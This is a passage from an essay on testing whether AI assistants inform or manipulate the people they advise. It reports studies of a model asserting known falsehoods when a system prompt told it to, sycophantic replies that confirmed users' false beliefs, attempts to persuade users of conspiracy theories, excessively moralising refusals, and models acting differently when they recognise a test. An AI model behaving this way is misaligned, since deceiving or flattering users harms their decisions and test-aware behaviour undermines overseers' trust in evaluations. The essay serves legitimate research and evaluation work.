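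This is the influence comparison with an unusual baseline: the cards were one-sided too, so the results show what a conversation adds to a one-sided card. They cannot show receiver benefit, because the researchers had invented the investment funds and health supplements, and neither option was really better. If one fund had really been better, the same design could have measured the truth advantage, since the model argued for the safe fund in some conversations and the risky one in others.

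People were less likely to change their minds in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it maligned other people. The appeals to fear may have backfired, or the model may have used them when someone was already resisting. Results in India differed from those in Britain or America in 22 of 24 comparisons.

Google uses these studies to test its models before release. In a policy update, Google DeepMind (2025) set a threshold for models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* (FSF stands for Frontier Safety Framework) says such thresholds mark abilities that, without safeguards, could heighten the risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind (2026) calls the manipulation threshold exploratory. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026)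 again has a chapter on harmful manipulation, including testing by outside groups. A threshold for changing beliefs helps in judging what a criminal could do with a model, but a model exceptionally good at explaining true things might also come close to it.

Anthropic has tested a model's ability to run an influence campaign on simulated targets. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, reports that a variant without safeguards scored within the range Anthropic associates with its second tier of manipulation risk. The company called the result inconclusive, partly because the targets were not human and partly because the test seemed too easy to show differences between strong models.

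The same document reports that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. When the harm seemed low, it more often followed a system prompt (the standing instructions that a business can give a model) that told it to assert something it could recognise as false. This resembles the opinion-change test, with the business in the user's place. An assistant might therefore inform people on its developer's website but not in a shop's app, so researchers need to test each product as customers receive it.

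It also helps to test for the opposite of sycophancy. In its June 2026 assessment of Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported much less sycophancy than in Sonnet 4.6, but slightly more "wet blanket" replies, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising. A model could become less sycophantic by judging each plan more accurately or by judging all plans more harshly. The fact-change test would separate these explanations, because only the first makes the verdict depend more on the plan.

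*How do AI models persuade?*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the political persuasion study by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues. DIGIT, a news site, reports that the models' persuasiveness depended most on the training they received after learning to continue text. Using a reward model to favour persuasive replies made the models less accurate. This is close to a direct test of what happens when developers select replies for their effect on people. However, the study measured the accuracy of the models' claims, not whether participants' beliefs became more accurate.

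AISI has also studied whether people who keep using a model benefit from it. *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025) presents its research on deception, persuasion and relationship-seeking, which involved nearly 100,000 participants. In studies that followed people over time, they sought more AI companionship while enjoying it less. A company that counted return visits as evidence of benefit would have misjudged how much they enjoyed it.

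Other tests measure only whether a model will try to persuade. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* reports that in August 2025 four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Opus, tried almost every time on controversial and conspiratorial topics, and less often on plainly harmful ones. Later GPT and Claude models did better on this test, while Gemini did worse. Refusals matter in practice. For example, when researchers told GPT-5.2 to promote conspiracy theories, it argued against them. But a count of attempts doesn't show whether they persuade the receiver, or whether the receiver can tell when the model is wrong.

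### What real conversations show

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgements that were not really their own, or act against their values. To protect privacy, they had Claude models rate the conversations and summarise groups of similar ones.

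A severe risk of distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such conversations daily. The model usually contributed by agreeing with what the user already believed, and rarely by inventing something. In one group of conversations, it treated technical glitches and chance events as proof that people were spying on the user, with replies such as "CONFIRMED".

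Moderate or severe risks of any of the three kinds were most common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8 per cent, compared with below 1 per cent in software development, which made up about 40 per cent of use. An overall average therefore understates how common these risks are when people ask for personal advice.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had happened. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some had ended relationships or sent confrontational messages because of it. In 0.018 per cent, users seemed to have acted against their own values, for example by sending a message the model had written, which they later regretted. Sharma and colleagues think these figures are probably too low, since people who regret following advice may never tell the chatbot.

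The figures could also be too high. If the rating model wrongly flagged 1 in 2,000 harmless conversations, those mistakes alone would produce a rate of 0.05 per cent. Over 95 per cent of its ratings came within one level of a person's, but the scale had only four levels, so a model that rated every conversation "mild" would come within one level of every rating except "severe". Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the rates as precise.

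The researchers found that users gave a higher share of thumbs-up ratings to conversations with a moderate or severe risk than to conversations in general. Users who appeared to have adopted false beliefs also gave better ratings than average. Users who appeared to have acted against their values gave much worse ratings, but that last result is partly circular, because the researchers identified these users partly by their expressions of regret.

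These ratings do not seem to have carried over directly to the model that Anthropic used to score answers in training. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited risky replies, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times, and selected the answers to which the scoring model gave the highest scores. This selection did not change the share of risky answers much, so the scoring model did not favour risky answers as users' ratings might suggest, but it did not reliably score them lower either.

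### Why logs cannot supply the missing comparison

Logs rarely contain the facts needed to check what the model said. The potentially false beliefs were most often about what another person thought or felt. If a woman describes her husband's behaviour and the model calls him a narcissist, a reader can see from the log that the model was too confident, but can't find out what the husband is like.

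Logs also lack a control group. A man who sends an angry message after talking to a chatbot might have sent a worse one without the chatbot. Comparing him with people who didn't use a chatbot would not solve this, because people who ask for help with an angry message are probably angrier to begin with.

Changes in who uses a model, and for what, can look like changes in the model. Suppose 8 per cent of relationship conversations are risky and 1 per cent of all others. If relationship conversations grow from 10 to 20 per cent of the total, the overall rate rises from 1.7 to 2.4 per cent, even if the model stays the same. Sharma and colleagues faced a similar problem in a study of more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. The share with moderate or severe risks rose, and it also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a change of subject cannot be the whole explanation.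 But more vulnerable people may have started leaving ratings, or people may have become more willing to confide in the model. The researchers could not say how much of the rise was due to new versions of Claude.

Logs are still the best way to choose which conversations to test, because they record what people ask and how they phrase it. Without logs, experimenters might guess these wrong.

### A combined protocol

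The following protocol combines methods from the experiments already described and is not an established procedure. It works best for decisions whose results become known whatever the user does. For example, a man deciding whether to fix his mortgage rate now or wait three months can later look up what happened to rates and work out which choice would have cost less. The bakery is a poor choice because if the woman decides not to open it, nobody will learn whether it would have survived.

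1. Collect real requests for advice from people who agree to share them. Write down in advance what each person wants and how to score the result.
2. Make paired versions of each request. In one pair, change a fact that should reverse the advice, such as the fee for leaving the man's current mortgage. In the other, keep the facts and change which answer he hopes to hear. Submit each version many times to the product that people actually use.
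3. Recruit people who face the same kind of decision. Ask which way they are leaning and how likely they think each outcome is.
4. Randomly assign them to receive no advice, the assistant's ordinary answer, the same answer without its praise, or an answer that the assistant wrote for someone else.
5. Record their decisions, and ask again how likely they think each outcome is.
6. When the results are known, score the decisions and the probabilities. Include everyone in the group they were assigned to, even if they ignored the advice.
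7. Repeat the tests when the developer releases a new version.

With invented figures for a choice between two mortgages, the last four steps might produce these results:

| Advice received | Followed the advice | Made the better choice |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 60% |
| Ordinary answer | 85% | 66% |
| Same answer without praise | 80% | 68% |
| Answer written for someone else | 78% | 54% |

The ordinary answer raised good choices by 6 points. The praise made 5 more people in 100 follow the advice but lowered good choices by 2 points, so 3.5 of those 5 were following wrong advice and 1.5 right advice. People given advice written for someone else followed it almost as readily as people given their own, and did worse than people given none. They were evidently poor at telling whether an answer fitted their case.

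Together with the paired prompts, results like these could support several different conclusions:

| Fact-change score | Opinion-change score | Effect on decisions | Receiver benefit | What the pattern supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Large | Positive | The assistant informs users, and they make good use of the information |
| High | Low | Small | None | The answers are informative, but users ignore them or already knew |
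| High | Low | Large | Negative | The verdicts follow the facts, but something else misleads users, such as one-sided reasons that make them too sure |
| Low | High | Large | None or negative | The assistant moves users by repeating what they hope to hear |
| Low | Low | Large | None or negative | The assistant moves users towards much the same answer whatever their case |
| Low | High or low | Large | Positive | The assistant helps in some other way, such as by encouraging people who are too cautious |

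### Cost and consent

The paired prompts cost little to run because they need no participants. Fifty requests, each written in six versions, produce 30,000 replies if each version is submitted 100 times. Another model can sort the replies into favourable and unfavourable, while people check a sample.

The experiment with users costs far more. Researchers need about 1,470 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the share of good decisions from 60 to 65 per cent, at the usual significance level. Four groups would require nearly 5,900 people, or about 8,400 if 30 per cent drop out before the outcomes are known. This is feasible, since Akbulut and colleagues recruited more than 10,000 people. But detecting a rise of only 2 points would take about 9,300 people per group. The developer may also have replaced the model by the time the outcomes are known.

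A company could reduce the cost by running the comparison inside its product. OpenAI, for example, could ask some consenting early users of an update what they decided and how it turned out. Companies have less reason to create a group that gets no advice, but comparing the old version with the new one would at least show which helps people more.

Consent is harder to obtain when people receive an answer written for someone else, because telling them in advance would change how they respond. Akbulut and colleagues, who faced a similar difficulty, told participants that the study was testing an investment or health platform, then explained the deception with a video and a compulsory quiz. They also judged it indefensible to cause participants real harm. By the same reasoning, researchers should use misleading advice only for invented decisions or ones with very little at stake. For a real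 mortgage decision, they could compare versions of an honest answer.

Sharing real conversations also raises a privacy problem. A request for advice about a marriage, for example, describes two people, and only one of them has agreed to share it. Researchers can change names and details, but they must check that the changes don't alter the right answer.

### When a model recognises the test

A model that recognises a test may behave differently than it does with ordinary users. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, LessWrong, 2026) discusses Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2. Investigators examined the model's internal activity, and a judge scored how strongly the model's actions were connected to signs that it was treating the situation as a test. The signs were connected to a concrete choice in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 35 per cent for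 Mythos 5.1.

Those figures don't show whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much, and cheema criticises Anthropic for offering little evidence on this. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic had reported only modest effects on behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) discusses a related habit, in which a model reasons about how someone will grade it. OpenAI also cautions that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

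Experimenters could measure how the appearance of a test affects a model by submitting the same paired prompts with and without a statement that this is a test, added at random. They would then compare the opinion-change scores. Shapira and colleagues did something similar when they told models that only a private grader would see their answers, which made little difference on short factual questions. However, a model may already respond to both versions as tests, and the comparison would then understate the effect.

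Small edits to real requests should look less artificial than prompts that researchers write from scratch. The experiment with users should look even less artificial, because people ask about their real concerns, such as a mortgage. If an assistant flatters users in the experiment but not in the paired prompts, researchers should give more weight to the experiment.

### What the rules would require someone to prove

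These tests could help to establish several of the conditions for a ban under Article 5 of the EU AI Act. The article prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of distorting people's behaviour. The distortion must appreciably impair their ability to make an informed decision and lead them to one they would not otherwise have made. It must also cause, or be likely to cause, significant harm.

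A regulator would therefore need more than a failed fact-change test to prove a breach. An assistant that praised every business plan would be giving worthless advice, but the regulator would also need evidence that the praise changed decisions and that people lost something significant. A randomised comparison can show whether the praise changed decisions. If 40 per cent of people invest after a plain answer and 55 per cent after the same answer with praise, the praise changed the decisions of at least 15 people in 100. The comparison cannot identify those people, so the woman with the bakery plan might still struggle to prove that she was one of them.

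The European Commission's guidelines on the ban distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is open about its aims and respects people's autonomy. To apply that distinction, a regulator could tell some users which techniques the assistant uses and see whether the techniques still work on them. The regulator could also compare how confident users are with how confident all the facts would justify them in being. Neither result alone would settle the legal question, since people can give in to pressure they fully understand.

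Anthropic's constitution, the January 2026 document that describes how Claude should behave, tells Claude to influence people by legitimate means such as evidence and sound argument, and to appeal to emotion or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. Breaking this rule doesn't require harm, so an assistant that shamed people into taking medicine they needed would break it even if their health improved. Researchers could look for breaches in the replies, for instance by checking whether a warning stays equally frightening when the danger becomes trivial, but someone would still have to judge which emotional appeals were relevant. The constitution also encourages Claude to behave the same whether or not it thinks someone is testing it, which researchers can check by telling it about the test in some conversations and not in others.

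OpenAI already has a rule that the factual part of an answer should not depend on how the user phrases the question, which is close to an opinion-change test. In October 2026, the company reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, around five values, including honesty and human agency. Human agency is harder to test than consistent facts. The paired prompts could show that an assistant's account of the mortgage fees stays the same when the man hopes for a different answer. To learn whether the assistant left the decision to him, researchers would also have to ask what he wanted before the conversation and whether he still stood by his choice months later.
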